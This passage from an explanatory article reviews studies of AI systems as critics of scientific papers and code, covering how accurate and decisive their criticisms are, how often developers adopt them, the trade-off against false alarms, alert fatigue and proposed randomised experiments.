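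The AI's correct criticisms were more often important than the human reviewers'. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60 per cent were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent of the best human reviewer's. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were not made by any human reviewer, and 82 per cent of those were correct.

The scientists' comments suggest that the AI often misjudged how much a point mattered. The most common complaint was that it did not know what a field treats as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, although CERN collaborations normally keep that material internal. The AI also demanded too much, or reported something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution study for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper explained that correction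 in an equation and several lines of text.

It is less certain which criticisms were wrong. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance because they rated most criticisms correct. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less affected by this imbalance, and by that measure the agreement is almost perfect.

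A high share of correct criticisms does not show that an AI can tell good papers from bad ones. All 82 papers were eventually published, and every AI review contained at least two criticisms, so criticism alone was not evidence against a paper. To help decide whether to accept a paper, a review must also show which criticisms are serious enough to justify rejection.

### Fatal flaws in good and bad papers alike

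Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, ran four public review systems, in six configurations, on 24 accepted and 24 rejected papers about AI safety. Jin classified each concern by whether the review treated it as decisive, meaning serious enough to block acceptance. For most of the systems that used a single AI reviewer, the share of decisive concerns was about the same for accepted and rejected papers. For one, running on Claude Opus, the shares were 49 and 52 per cent respectively.

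That system raised about 11 concerns per paper and rated about five of them "decisive", or fatal, in accepted and rejected papers alike. If a "decisive" rating is treated as an alert, its likelihood ratio is 52/49, or 1.06. A reader with a d′ of 1.5 should lower the criterion by only 0.04 in response, but a reader who believes that all five flaws are fatal will lower it much further and reject more papers of both kinds. A system that used several cooperating AI agents did better, with rates of 10 per cent on accepted papers and 21 per cent on rejected ones. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of 2.1 and an ideal shift in the criterion of about 0.5.

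The Claude Opus system still produced useful criticism. On rejected papers, it found 68 per cent of the problems that the area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend a decision, had treated as decisive. But only a third of the concerns it rated decisive matched one of those problems. Someone with time to investigate every concern could learn a lot from such a review. Reading only the most serious concerns would not help much, because the system also rated at least 90 per cent of its top three concerns on accepted papers as decisive.

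When Jin ran the same system on GPT-4o, an older model, it raised half as many concerns, and its decisive concerns per accepted paper fell from about five to one. It also found only 26 per cent of the decisive problems in rejected papers. A higher criterion for raising concerns would produce this pattern, though the older model may also be worse at finding problems.

The study is small, and for most of the systems Jin had to infer from the wording which concerns were decisive. The systems also saw the final, corrected versions of accepted papers but the original versions of rejected ones. This design flaw strengthens the result, because it should have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

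Acceptance is a weak stand-in for quality, however. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees independently judged the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Suppose that half of all papers are flawed and that committees put a quarter of papers in the wrong group. A system that flags 80 per cent of flawed papers and 20 per cent of sound ones would then flag 65 per cent of rejected papers and 35 per cent of accepted ones, and its apparent d′ would fall from 1.68 to 0.77. But noise of this size would only halve the gap between the two groups, so the observed gap of 3 points would correspond to a true gap of 6, which is still very small.

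Committees also reject papers for reasons other than errors. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, list ten common criteria for judging papers and argue that reviewers can check only one of them, complete reporting, fairly reliably at the time of the decision. Nobody can yet verify a paper's novelty or importance, and no fixed rule turns the criteria into a verdict. If most rejected papers were sound but unoriginal, a system that detected errors perfectly could still fail to separate them from accepted papers. Jin's results are therefore better evidence that the systems weight criteria differently from the committees than that the systems can't recognise flawed research.

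### What developers do with AI comments on code

The measured rate at which developers act on AI comments depends heavily on what counts as acting. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI comments on open-source Python projects and counted those whose discussion someone had marked as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 open-source projects and counted a code suggestion only if the developers merged something close to it. OpenAI's own report, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), counts comments that led the author to change the code. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written guidelines.

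| Reviewer | What counts as success | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Discussion marked as resolved | 73% | Cynthia and colleagues |
| Cursor | Discussion marked as resolved | 67% | Cynthia and colleagues |
| Codex | Discussion marked as resolved | 55% | Cynthia and colleagues |
| OpenAI's reviewer, used internally | Author changes the code | 53% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Comment resolved (estimate) | about 40% | *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* |
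| 16 AI reviewers | Suggested code merged | 17% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Human reviewers on the same projects | Suggested code merged | 57% | Zhong and colleagues |

None of these rates measures how many comments were right. A developer can mark a discussion as resolved without fixing anything, or apply a harmless but pointless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. Convenience seems to affect acceptance, since Cynthia and colleagues found that developers accepted 76 per cent of comments with ready-made code and 65 per cent of those without it.

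A change to the code doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that wrongly accepts −3 as a quantity. If the developer reformats the line, the reviewer's comment becomes outdated, but the function still accepts −3. In tests on small artificial programs, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved wrongly marked them resolved in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the fault remained. The rate in real projects is unknown.

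Low resolution and adoption rates can also understate how many comments were good. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions still marked as unresolved, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the AI's point. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. In 24 per cent of cases, the developer had fixed the problem differently.

Another 29 per cent of that sample were incorrect. If the same share applied to all unadopted suggestions, about a quarter of everything the AI reviewers suggested would be wrong. The true share could be lower, because developers may be more likely to reply when a suggestion is wrong. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1 per cent of its own tool's findings as incorrect. That figure is probably too low, because it doesn't count wrong findings that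 engineers ignored.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early*, Anthropic's tool also increased the share of the company's code changes that received substantive review comments, from 16 to 54 per cent. Like the difference between 54 and 78 per cent in OpenAI's early summary experiment, this rise could come from better discrimination, a lower criterion or both.

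Few of these reports count missed errors. *The Verification Stack* (2026), by OpenHands, a developer of coding agents, reports a figure called "recall", but this is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the AI, so a bug that nobody mentioned doesn't lower it. The AI's "precision" is the share of its suggestions that developers adopted, and a review with no suggestions gets a perfect score even if the code has many bugs. OpenHands compares this precision with that of human reviewers, but 85 per cent of the time the humans reviewed the code after the AI had commented, so their results can't show how they would do alone.

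### Fewer and surer comments

OpenAI chose to have its code reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool, however many bugs it can find. They judge the value of a comment by this formula:

Value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is therefore worth making if

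P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that would save an hour if correct is then worth making when it has at least a 21 per cent chance of being right. The threshold rises to 75 per cent for a point of style that would save 10 minutes, and falls to 3 per cent for a bug that would waste an eight-hour day. A good critic should therefore report a serious bug even when it is doubtful, but leave out doubtful points of style.

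Asking for fewer comments only raises the AI's criterion for flagging problems. To improve its discrimination, OpenAI gave the model access to the whole codebase and let it run the code. The model then found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI makes the opposite trade-off when it uses automated checks to train models, accepting oversensitive checkers to catch more mistakes. This fits the training experiments in which missed errors did more harm than false alarms.

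A strict limit on comments can make a good AI critic leave out valid criticisms. Kim and colleagues tested a paper reviewer built on GPT-5.4 with a limit of 5 criticisms per paper and then 15. With the higher limit, it wrote twice as many criticisms, and about 95 per cent were still correct, significant and well supported, according to an AI judge. The share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that it covered rose from 27 to 42 per cent.

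The formula also leaves out how people respond when the critic makes no comments. A stricter critic comments on less code, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may take a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Whether reviewers begin to ignore the comments

People stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many false or trivial ones, a problem called alert fatigue. In a customer story about the software company Datadog, OpenAI reports that engineers often ignored earlier AI review tools because their suggestions were too shallow or noisy. That is plausible, but OpenAI was promoting a competing product.

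AI reviewers' comments on open-source code usually get no reply. In Zhong and colleagues' study, about 85 per cent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. Roughly a quarter of AI reviews of human-written code led to a related change without discussion, so about six in ten received neither a reply nor a change. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, only 7 per cent of unresolved comments received a reply.

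A developer who doesn't respond to a comment may have read it and seen that it was wrong, so silence does not prove fatigue. Ignoring most comments from a poor critic is also sensible. Harmful fatigue would mean that developers act on a smaller share of the correct comments as the total number of comments grows. None of these studies tracked developers' responses to correct comments over time.

Developers may also become careless and approve code too readily. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research that found declining vigilance and more rubber-stamping in code review.

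### What logs and random withholding could add

Researchers could answer some of these questions with better logs. A review system could keep every critique it generates, including those it doesn't show, and record which ones the reviewer opened. If it also asked developers why they dismissed each comment, researchers could separate wrong comments from correct ones that the developers thought too minor to fix. Reviewers could also record a verdict before they see the critique, though knowing that help is coming may make them search less carefully.

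A company could learn what reviewers would have done unaided by withholding AI critiques at random. The AI would review every code change, but the software would show reviewers its critiques for only half of them and store the rest. Because the AI's verdict would be recorded for every change, researchers could compare reviewers' decisions on similar changes with and without its help. The software could release each stored critique after the reviewer decides but before the change takes effect, so no serious warning would be lost.

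Reviewers would need to know when the software was withholding a critique, or they might think the AI had found nothing wrong. Even when reviewing changes without a critique, they might have lost the habit of searching carefully, so a few teams should work without the AI for longer.

The researchers would still need blinded experts to check a random sample of changes from both halves for flaws. Later bug fixes and reversals would reveal more flaws, as cancer registries reveal missed tumours. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes at OpenAI now need later bug fixes, but they give no figures and have no comparison group.

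If reviewers catch half of the flawed changes without critiques and 60 per cent with them, a study would need about 385 flawed changes in each half of the sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If one change in ten is flawed, each half would need about 3,850 changes in total. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, so the main constraint would be the experts' time rather than the supply of changes.

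A conference could do the same by withholding the AI review from a random half of its papers. If committees rejected a larger share of the papers with AI reviews, a second committee could judge a sample from both halves without seeing those reviews. If AI reviews improve discrimination, the extra rejections should fall mainly on papers the second committee also rejects, whereas if they only make committees stricter, the extra rejections should be spread more evenly. Biswas and colleagues cite a large randomised study of AI feedback to reviewers at another conference, ICLR 2025, so random assignment is practical on this scale.
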